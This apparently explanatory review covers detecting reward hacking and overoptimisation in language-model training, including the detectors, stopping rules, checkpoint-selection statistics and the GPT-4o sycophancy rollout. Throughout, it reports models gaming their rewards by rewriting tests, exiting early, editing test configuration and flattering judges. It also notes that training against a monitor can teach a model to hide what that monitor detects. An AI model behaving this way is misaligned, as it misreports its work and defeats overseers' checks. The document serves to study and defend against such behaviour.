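Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 80% of runs heading for harm and in 10% of healthy ones. If the overseer starts with a 20% probability of a harmful flaw, an alarm raises it to 67% and no alarm lowers it to 5%. Early agreement lowered the same probability only to 19.1%. But false alarms add up over a run. If its errors are independent, a detector that raises a false alarm at 5% of healthy checkpoints will raise at least one in 40% of healthy runs with ten checkpoints.

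Forecasts made before training, such as those of Deng and colleagues, give the earliest warning but require a known exploit. The methods below use measurements from the training run.

### Distance from a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues made an early attempt at detection in their study of nine flawed proxies. Their detectors use a trusted policy, usually a small model that people have checked and found acceptable. They run an unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. A large difference counts as suspicious. Two detectors average the difference over a rollout, one using the Jensen–Shannon measure and the other the Hellinger distance, and a third takes the range of the Hellinger distance.

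The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Flaw in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses average speed in place of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Measures speed only near a merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
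| Ignores political cost of pandemic rules | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector was close to chance on at least one task, and the samples were tiny. The pandemic task had six bad policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so a score of 88.1% means the detector ordered 37 pairs correctly. Some differences between detectors may be luck.

These detectors don't use proxy reward, so they do well on independence. But training is supposed to change a policy, and a much better policy may be as far from the trusted one as a harmful policy is. A short distance isn't reassuring either, as Laidlaw and colleagues found in the glucose simulator.

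### Recognising hacks in text

Detectors for language models have improved greatly since then. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six ordinary language models to classify 5,021 responses from public datasets as hacks or honest work. The best model had an AUROC of 96.2% and was right about 93% of the time. These results aren't directly comparable with those of the earlier detectors, which judged whole policies in simulators.

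The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long tasks that involve tools than on the other datasets. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a much worse result from a small test on 40 records of agents at work. A language model that saw only the task, the agent's actions and the outcome was right 36.4% of the time and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. Such a record shows what the agent tried but not whether the attempt affected its score.

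Other detectors use the model's internal activity. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained classifiers to tell a model fine-tuned on reward hacking from one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. They then applied the classifiers to models whose fine-tuning data contained only 5% hacking examples. The classifiers agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers with an F1 score between 0.76 and 0.91 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). This method can raise an alarm some words before the model finishes an answer, but it doesn't give warning steps ahead in a training run.

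All these detectors can only detect hacks that are already happening, and hacks are very rare early in training. The coding model that learned to replace its own tests, for example, hacked in only 0.09% of cases at first. One of the best detectors in *RH-Detect* wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest responses, so an overseer using it on that model at that stage would get about 24 false flags for every real hack. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide what the monitor detects.

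### An agent that reads training logs

A hack that is hard to recognise in one response may be easier to see as a trend. Wang and colleagues tested this in CHERRL, where the planted bonuses give every run a known onset. Their detector is a language-model agent that reads the training log. For each rollout it can see the step, the prompt, the output, the rubric and the proxy score, but not the clean score or the bonus. In successful cases it proceeded roughly as follows:

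1. Compare early and late outputs, and guess which shortcut has become common.
2. Count how often the shortcut appears at steps spread across the run.
3. Narrow the search to the steps where it starts to spread.
4. Read high-scoring outputs from those steps and report an onset.

The table shows the results for the better of two versions.

| Task | Feature | Reference onset | Reported onset | Error in steps |
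|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite closing | 68 | 75 | +7 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 86 | −5 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 132 | +16 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 383 | +82 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 454 | −6 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 482 | +4 |

The agent found the hacking in all six runs and dated its onset with an average error of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the fixed layout, which spread so gradually that its estimated onset ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold. Reading a log cost about five cents. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. General-purpose coding agents found it in all six but dated its onset less accurately, with total errors of 198 to 420 steps across the runs, compared with 120 for the first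 agent.

These are errors in dating an onset after the fact, so they are weak evidence of the delay in a live run. The agent worked backwards from complete logs, including late outputs in which the shortcut was common. An overseer at step 75 has no late outputs to compare with. When Wang and colleagues severely limited the number of searches, the agent often placed the onset near the end of the run, where the shortcut was most obvious.

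The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because all six test runs contained hacking. Wang and colleagues had two CHERRL runs in which the policy never exploited the bonus, but left them out of the test. The agent can also misidentify the cause even when it gets the date right. Its other version dated self-praise in health answers to within one step, but described the problem as a formatting template.

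### Changing an answer's form

An overseer can also test whether a high score survives changes that should not matter. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, do this by making two sets of variants of each output. Five variants change the format and keep the meaning, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. Another five paraphrase the text or extract its main points and keep the format. The scorer then rates them all, and the Evaluator Stress Test computes

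G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content)

where each Δ is the average drop in score under that kind of change. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) The test flags an output if G is above about 0.6, meaning that its score depends more on format than on content.

In one comparison, a judge gave two answers nearly equal scores, 8.1 and 8.2 out of 10, but people gave them 7.9 and 5.1. For the better answer, changing the format lowered the judge's score by 0.08 and changing the content lowered it by 0.15, so G is about 0.35. For the worse one, changing the format lowered the score by 0.31, but changing the content raised it by 0.12, so G is about 1.6. Akter and colleagues define G as lying between 0 and 1, but that holds only if neither kind of change raises the score. G could also mislead with a very consistent judge, which would give a faithful paraphrase the same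 score as the original, so even a trivial effect of format could push G close to 1.

In simulated environments, overseers can slightly change features such as the physics settings and measure the reward again. If an agent's high reward vanishes, the agent was probably exploiting a bug.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the test flags.

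| Setting | Labelled cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 simulated environments | 2,156 | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Four language tasks | 1,200 | 74.2% | 78.6% |

The language figures are probably a little high, because they are identical to those for the best of eight combinations of task and judge. The average over all eight is about 72% precision and 76% recall. People classified 17.1% of the outputs as gaming the judge. At those average rates, out of 1,000 outputs, the system would catch about 130 of the 171 that game the judge and wrongly flag about 50 of the other 829.

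The language results come from a system that combines the stress test with two other detectors. One checks whether the reasoning is valid, and the other tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. On its own, the stress test caught only 12% to 18% of exploits that do not depend on format, such as confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations. The correlation tracker caught 67% to 71% of these. The tracker needs people to supply the human scores, although Akter and colleagues describe the system as needing no new human labels after calibration.

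In runs with ten checkpoints, the alarm typically came three checkpoints before the human win rate fell below 50%. Quality could have peaked well before that, so the alarm gave less warning of the peak itself, and possibly none. The system added about 2% to the computation.

### Abilities that appear before the exploit

A policy may learn how an exploit works before it uses it often. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME), looked for signs of this in a coding model with 14 billion parameters. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes: a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit early, or alter the file that configures the tests. A complete test suite provided the gold reward. The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked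 at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of problems and attempted solutions, and asked about three things:

- **Correctness self-assessment:** does this program solve the problem?
- **Proxy recognition:** would a limited set of tests accept it?
- **Exploit reasoning:** is there a specific way it could pass the tests without solving the problem?

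Two other language models rated the answers from 0 to 5 without seeing any test results. People audited 600 ratings and agreed with 92% of them. The joint score is the share of known hacks for which the model's answers scored at least 4 on all three questions. The researchers counted hacking as sustained once at least 25% of the model's own programs were hacks at two evaluations in a row.

| Step | Event |
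|---|---|
| 27 | Correctness self-assessment passes its threshold |
| 47 | Proxy recognition passes its threshold |
| about 100 | Gold pass rate peaks |
| 103 | Exploit reasoning passes its threshold |
| 124 | Joint score passes 0.35 |
| 164 | Hacking becomes sustained |

The joint score therefore gave about 40 steps' warning of sustained hacking. It also distinguished checkpoints that an overseer watching only for hacks would have treated alike. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of programs were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% if the joint score was low and 37% if it was high.

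However, the alarm came about 24 steps after the turning point. Gold reward began to fall before hacking was common because the model was writing more programs that passed the incomplete tests but only partly solved the problem, and these did not count as hacks. An overseer who stopped training at step 124 would have avoided most of the period of sustained hacking but would already have passed the best checkpoint. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, though they found the same order of events with nearby values.

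The first two abilities appeared well before the peak, but a model that is simply getting better at programming might acquire them too. High ratings also don't require accurate answers. At step 40, after the self-assessment score had passed its threshold, the model still treated 82% of the known hacks as correct solutions. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model acknowledged that the output was wrong.

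The researchers copied the model at about step 180 and continued training with different rewards to see whether the abilities would disappear with the hacking. Under the gold reward, the hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the joint score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps, they switched one copy back to the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear in the original run. When they instead closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the remaining one, and its exploit reasoning about that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before the matching hacks did.

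A low hacking rate after a repair doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to hack, which matters if the reward could later develop another flaw. But the joint score would have kept triggering a warning throughout the 80 steps of gold-reward training, when there was almost no hacking. The score measures whether the model could exploit a flaw, so an overseer still has to find out whether the reward contains one.

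The method also depends on a set of known hacks, which the researchers identified with the complete test suite. An overseer without that suite would have to write examples by hand, and could cover only loopholes that someone had already thought of. Reading the model's reasoning during training is easier but less informative, because about a third of the exploit understanding that the questions revealed did not appear in that reasoning.

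Signals in the model's internal activity came slightly earlier, at steps 22, 43 and 96. The researchers found these signals using a checkpoint from step 200, after hacking had taken over, so the signals would not have been available during a first run. Removing the corresponding directions from the model's activity cut the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed its ordinary coding accuracy, which suggests that the abilities contribute to hacking.

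### When does a second scorer help?

A simpler plan is to score the policy's outputs with a second model and watch for a gap between its scores and the proxy's. This works only if the second model makes different mistakes from the proxy. The separate train and test preference models described earlier, for example, could not reveal a flaw present in both halves of their data.

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers of equal quality, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The proxy reward and a second score each have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The two errors share a part with variance ρ and are otherwise independent, so their correlation is ρ. The highest of 100 such errors averages 2.5, so selection raises proxy reward by 2.5 on average without improving quality. It raises the second score by only 2.5ρ on average, because only the shared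 part of the error affects both scores.

| Correlation between errors | Rise in proxy reward | Rise in second score | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.56 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

When the two scorers' errors are independent, the gap between their scores shows the whole false gain. At an error correlation of 0.8, four fifths of the false gain also appears in the second scorer's score, so the gap shows only one fifth of it.

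Adding more scorers does not solve this. The average of J scorers has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/J, the same as the average of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent scorers. This effective number stays below 1/ρ however large J becomes, so at a correlation of 0.5 it is always less than two.

Disagreement among scorers doesn't reveal shared errors either. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the scores alone can reveal them. If every scorer gives an answer 8, its true value may be 8, or it may be 5 with every scorer overrating it by 3. Disagreement can still catch errors that scorers don't share. In the comparison by Akter and colleagues, disagreement among reward models reached an F1 of 0.69, against 0.73 for their own system.

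Real judges share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges in a panel were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set if their errors were independent.

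Choosing a different kind of model may not make errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made correlated errors. A scorer can also share errors with the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers they would have given, and so overrate weaker models, especially those from the same provider.

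Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and the weaker open ones, with an average error correlation of 0.07. The open models were right only about two thirds of the time, but an overseer can reduce random errors by averaging over many outputs. If a second scorer's independent errors have a standard deviation of 3, its average over 900 outputs has a standard error of 0.1, small enough to reveal any gap in the table above except the last. Averaging does not remove errors shared with the proxy, so a noisy scorer with independent errors can give better warning than an accurate one that shares the proxy's mistakes. But these correlations come from ordinary outputs, and training may favour unusual ones that both models score too highly.

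The safest second measure works by a different mechanism, such as running a program against a complete set of tests or asking people to check the facts. Even then, an overseer can misjudge how much error the scorers share. If the overseer subtracts a noisy measure of quality from every score, the same noise enters every estimated error and looks like a shared mistake. Afrin and Shihab show that using two measures of quality can remove this effect if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the scorers' errors.

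## How do practitioners decide when to stop training?

The best time to stop is the turning point, but developers can't find it on the proxy's curve because that curve keeps rising. Instead, they use four main kinds of rule, each based on its own assumption about where the turning point lies.

| Rule | Assumption about the turning point | How the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after a fixed number of steps | It comes after the chosen step | Runs differ, and some peak earlier |
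| Limit the KL divergence | It comes at a distance the developer can estimate | The distance varies with the proxy, the data and the training method |
| Keep the checkpoint with the best held-out score | It lies near a saved checkpoint, and the evaluation can find it | Noise picks the winner, or the evaluation shares the proxy's flaw |
| Stop at the first warning | Something measurable changes before it | The warning comes late, or comes in a healthy run |

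### A fixed number of steps

*MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents to do machine-learning work with software tools, reports results from the final checkpoint after 100 updates, with no KL penalty. Using the final checkpoint takes no extra work and prevents a developer from picking a flattering one afterwards. But developers often choose the number of updates to fit their computing budget, which is unrelated to the turning point.

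*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) chose step 200 for its main comparisons for that reason. It trained small student models to imitate larger teacher models and tested them on seven benchmarks. At step 200, the smallest student scored 15.0% with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and 14.3% with an 8-billion-parameter one. By step 260, the order had reversed, with scores of 13.2% and 14.9% respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, so part of the reversal may be due to chance.

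The chosen step can also change which proxy looks better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a policy trained against an off-the-shelf judge had a gold rating of 542 at step 460, while a policy trained against a version of the same judge fine-tuned for the task had 501. But the second policy had earlier reached 803, higher than the first ever did. A developer who looked only at step 460 would have concluded that fine-tuning the judge did harm.

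Onset forecasts like those of Deng and colleagues could give a better-founded number of steps, though only for exploits the developer already knows about.

### A limit on distance

With a KL budget, training ends when the policy has moved a set number of nats from its starting point. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes much of the research in this area as working out how best to use such a budget. A KL penalty works more gradually, since the policy settles where the extra proxy reward from moving further no longer exceeds the added penalty.

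Within one training recipe, practitioners can use a limit on KL divergence or a limit on steps almost interchangeably. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the divergence.

They also trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. The strength of the penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made gold reward level off sooner, so they described its effect on gold reward as "akin to early stopping". They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

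At a given KL divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy reward than the unpenalised ones but the same gold reward, so they must have produced different outputs that the gold model scored equally. A penalised run takes more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and the extra steps may lead it to outputs that the proxy overrates. An overseer who compared the policies by proxy reward would prefer the penalised one but get no more gold reward from it. The equivalence should stop holding as proxies improve, because if a proxy were nearly as accurate as the gold model, extra proxy reward at the same KL divergence would have to bring extra gold reward.

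A KL budget doesn't determine how good the final policy will be, because how training reaches that KL divergence can matter too. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained summarisers with a KL penalty but regularly reset its reference point to the current policy. In theory, training through i such rounds leads to the same policy as a single penalty of 1/i the strength. In practice, the resets gave a 1-billion-parameter model higher gold reward at a given KL divergence than any fixed penalty they tried. The gold model preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% under the best fixed penalty.

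Whether a penalty helps depends on the proxy. Ackermann and colleagues also trained two sizes of model on school mathematics problems, using two proxies. One used fixed rules to check the answer and its format, and the other was a small language model acting as judge. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Proxy | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
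|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points when fixed rules gave the reward, but it kept the larger model's score from collapsing to almost zero when the judge did. Gradient regularisation, the paper's own method, steers training away from policies whose proxy reward changes sharply when the parameters change slightly. It did best in all four cases.

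Several recent large training runs with rule-based rewards have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the more basic objection that training under a KL limit still optimises the flawed proxy, only within a smaller region.

### How much distance does the data support?

A proxy trained on more comparisons should be safe to optimise further. Aouad and colleagues work out how much further, using a simplified model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. If the training data contain M comparisons and the KL budget is K nats, the average gain in gold reward is at most

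σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

They also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, a policy can achieve at least a constant fraction of roughly this amount. Apart from the effect of p, the attainable gain therefore grows as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller.

When K is smaller than log(pM), the gain grows as √K, much like the early part of the fitted curves above. Once K passes about log(pM), increasing it further can't raise the limit, because the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are best. Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows in line with log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

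Under this rule, ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 (log 10) more nats. For example, if pM is 10,000, the data supports about 9.2 nats and a gain of at most about 4.3σ. Ten times the data supports 11.5 nats and a gain of at most 4.8σ, a limit 12% higher.

To test the square-root law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels, and used each for best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the curve explained 95% to 96%. An idealised version of reinforcement learning, which reweights sampled responses instead of training a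 policy, gave similar results.

The evidence is strong for slow growth but weaker for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well as one in √(log M) (99.0% against 99.2%). The fits also concern the height of the peak when the best n is selected using the gold model, so they don't test whether the peak moves outwards by 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data.

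A developer can't calculate a budget from the formula either, because p is unknown for a real system. The 2.3 nats per tenfold increase doesn't depend on p, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for setting a first one. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so its budget would need a different scale.

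### Stopping when proxy gains slow down

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that requires a bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, but no gold reward during training. The angle is measured in a geometry where policies are points and rewards are directions.

Once the policy has met a face of the polytope and turned, it moves at some angle φ to the proxy, and its proxy gain per unit of distance falls to cos φ times the initial rate. The true reward could lie up to θ further away on the other side. In the worst case, the policy is then moving at an angle of φ + θ to the true reward, which falls if this exceeds 90°. That happens when cos φ is less than sin θ, so the rule is to stop when

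current proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × initial proxy gain per unit of distance

If θ is 30°, training stops when the rate of gain drops below half its initial value. If θ is 10°, training can continue until the rate drops below 17% of its initial value.

In the earlier example of an assistant that gives long or short answers, both flawed proxies were about 53° from the true reward, so training should stop when the rate of gain drops below 80%. Under proxy B, the rate drops to 45% at the first edge of the square. Training stops there, at the peak true reward of 1.25, and avoids the later fall to 1.00. Under proxy A, the rate drops to 18% at the first edge, so training stops at a true reward of 1.18, although continuing would have raised it to 2.00. The rule has to treat the two proxies alike because a true reward within 53° of proxy A could have fallen beyond that edge.

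Karwowski and colleagues prove that, when the rate of proxy gain never increases, stopping here gives the best worst-case result of any point on the training path. In their small random environments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

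The guarantee depends on the bound chosen for θ. Training stops earlier than necessary if the bound is too large, and the decline can be as bad as with no rule if it is too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the method and amount of data used to learn the reward, or from an expensive evaluation such as expert judgement.

An overseer can't reliably bound the angle by judging a sample of the policy's ordinary outputs, because the angle gives full weight to outputs that the policy almost never produces. In the earlier example with good, useless and harmful answers, the correlation between the reward model's scores and true reward was 0.998. An overseer who treated this as the cosine of the angle would put θ at about 3.4°, but the actual angle is 120°. With that bound, the rule would let training continue until the policy always gave the harmful answer. To get a trustworthy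 bound, the overseer needs to judge outputs chosen to expose the proxy's mistakes, including outputs that the policy rarely produces.

The method is also hard to apply to a language model because it requires the frequency of every action in every state. Developers could only approximate these frequencies from rollouts, which would take extra compute and add noise.

### Choosing among checkpoints

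A developer can train past the turning point and then return to an earlier checkpoint, instead of predicting when to stop. *AIPO* (2026), which trains models to reason, ran every method for 200 steps, evaluated it on held-out problems every 10 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best score. It then reported results on separate test sets. The choice of checkpoint made little difference because scores stayed nearly flat after 100 to 120 steps. It mattered more in *BuggyMLE* (2026), which trains agents to repair machine-learning code. In its run on the hardest tasks, the same rule selected the checkpoint at step 400, before a late collapse.

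Held-out tasks guard against overoptimisation only if practitioners score them with a better measure than the proxy. The validation scores in *BuggyMLE* depend on each run's reward function, so a flaw in that function could distort both training and selection.

A developer also needs to have saved the right checkpoint. The launch script for *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* saved the model's weights only every 50 steps, although the researchers evaluated its outputs every 10, so the best policy they evaluated could be up to 20 steps from the nearest saved copy.

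Some developers stop when a score hasn't improved for several evaluations. *Critical-State RL* (2026) simulates this with a proxy reward of 1 − e^(−x) and a true reward that is lower by 0.15x, where x is the amount of optimisation. True reward peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. With some noise in the evaluations, stopping after four without improvement ends training at step 9.2 on average if the score is true reward, and at step 19.0 if it is the proxy. The later stop gives a true reward only about 3% below the peak, because true reward changes slowly near its peak. But the rule ends training on the proxy only because this proxy levels off. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, proxy reward kept rising well after true reward had started to fall.

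### How many comparisons does the choice need?

In *What Broke & Why*, an engineer's account of training small models, Verma (2026) shows how noise can determine which checkpoint is selected. Verma selected checkpoints of a search agent using about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on one dataset and 41.7% on another. With 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and the rankings of neighbouring checkpoints changed.

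Suppose an overseer wants to detect a three-point fall in win rate between two checkpoints. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses a difference of this size in its worked example, with the usual targets of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the win rate p is near 50% and the comparisons are independent, each checkpoint needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

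comparisons. Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. Ten checkpoints would need 44,000 comparisons, about two thirds of the number that Stiennon and colleagues released from their whole project.

Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing checkpoints, reasoning that a margin of error of about 4.4 points on one score is small enough to detect a five-point gap. But comparing checkpoints depends on the difference between two scores, which has a margin of 6.2 points if the scores are independent. With 500 questions, an overseer would detect a true five-point gap only about 35% of the time.

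Other designs need fewer comparisons. If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, some of the noise cancels, and a correlation of 0.5 between their results halves the number needed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this correlation in its calculations. Raters can also compare the two checkpoints' answers directly, without a reference answer. When the win rate against a reference is near 50%, a three-point fall corresponds to the later checkpoint winning roughly 47% of comparisons with the earlier one. Detecting that takes about 2,200 comparisons in total, a quarter of the 8,800 in the original design.

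Testing many pairs of checkpoints further raises the number of comparisons needed. *evalci* corrects for every pair a user tests, and ten checkpoints make 45 pairs. At the strictest level of its correction, the original design would need about 9,400 comparisons per checkpoint.

The highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good that checkpoint is, because a checkpoint is more likely to come first when luck has raised its score. The table shows the average overstatement, in percentage points, if all the checkpoints are equally good, have a true score of 50% and have independent errors.

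| Comparisons per checkpoint | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 15.6 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| 500 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 4,400 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

This effect alone could produce falls about as large as the 7 and 11 points Verma saw. Published results can contain the same bias. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) notes that most papers in its field don't state how they chose a checkpoint. In its own experiments, reporting the best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed step raised scores by an average of 1.7 to 2.0 points. Some of that gain may come from the best checkpoint actually being better.

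Rescoring the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes the overstatement but can't correct a wrong choice. More comparisons don't remove all the noise either, because the model's ability itself varies from one checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calculates that a developer needs at least nine checkpoints to estimate this variation reasonably well.

Choosing the wrong checkpoint often does little harm, however. When quality declines gradually, gold reward is fairly flat around its peak, so neighbouring checkpoints that are hard to tell apart are also nearly equal in quality. The danger is greater when a policy discovers an exploit and quality drops sharply, but a drop of 20 points takes far fewer comparisons to detect.

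### Stopping at the first warning

A warning rule needs a signal that appears before quality has fallen far, but not an estimate of the turning point. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a trial if KL divergence rises too quickly for several steps in a row, or if training reward falls sharply or stays at zero. These conditions catch unstable or unproductive runs, as intended. They would often miss overoptimisation, because training reward rises and the policy may drift slowly. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

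Requiring several warnings in a row reduces false alarms. The detector in the earlier example raised a false alarm in 40% of healthy runs, but it would stop only about 2% of them if it had to flag two checkpoints in a row. Waiting for the second flag delays stopping by one checkpoint in the runs that really are going wrong. Saved checkpoints make the delay less harmful, but the developer still has to decide how far back to go. In the PRIME experiment described earlier, the alarm came about 24 steps after gold reward had peaked, so returning to the checkpoint just before the alarm would have recovered only part of the loss.

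After a warning, a developer can also repair the proxy and continue training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) test this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. At intervals during training, a language model reads rollouts and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies the penalties to every rollout. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue longer and ended with better results. The repair still depends on the language model detecting the habit, so it delays the decline without showing when it will begin.

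## When can an overseer safely check less often?

A rule that stops training at the first warning works only while somebody is checking for warnings. Checks take money and expert time, and after a long period without warnings, another one seems wasteful. An overseer can save on checks by ending them, running them less often, or handing them over to automated monitors, but each of these choices needs its own justification.

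An overseer can reasonably stop checking once nothing the checks cover can change. Suppose an overseer checks a finished policy 30 times on a steady stream of similar prompts, reads 300 outputs each time, and finds no failures. By the rule of three, those 9,000 clean outputs put the failure rate below about one in 3,000, and another 300 would hardly lower that limit. But if training continued between checks, the samples came from 30 different policies, and only the last 300 outputs came from the current one. The limit for the current policy is therefore still 1%, as it was after the first check.

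Checking less often makes sense if a failure cannot grow far between two checks and the developer can return to a saved checkpoint. The first condition depends on how fast failures grow, and an overseer can learn little about that from a clean record. In the CHERRL experiments, three of the eight runs with a planted flaw reached onset within 200 steps, and three more did so by step 478. Suppose an overseer starts with a 20% probability that the scorer has such a flaw. The chance of onset in the first 200 steps is then 7.5%. After 200 clean steps, the chance of onset by step 478 is 8.1%, so the next 278 steps are about as risky as the first 200. Eight runs are too few for exact figures, but they don't support checking less often after a clean start.

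Automated monitors can replace people if the overseer has measured what the monitors miss on current outputs and the monitors don't make the same mistakes as the scorer. Monitors are appealing because they can read every rollout, while a person can read only a sample.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People may check a model and still have little influence on the decision to release it, as happened when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests that came before a release. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked with the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests looked mainly for harm that malicious users could do. A small number of users also tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares versions on aggregate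 figures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, though they were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had not yet built its research on related problems into the release process, so no release test measured sycophancy. The company released the model because of the good results, despite the testers' unease. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic. Staff changed its system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

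The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

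The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, so part of the evidence for launching came from a measure close to one the model had just been trained to increase. The test therefore shared some of the proxy's flaws. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI overrode them.

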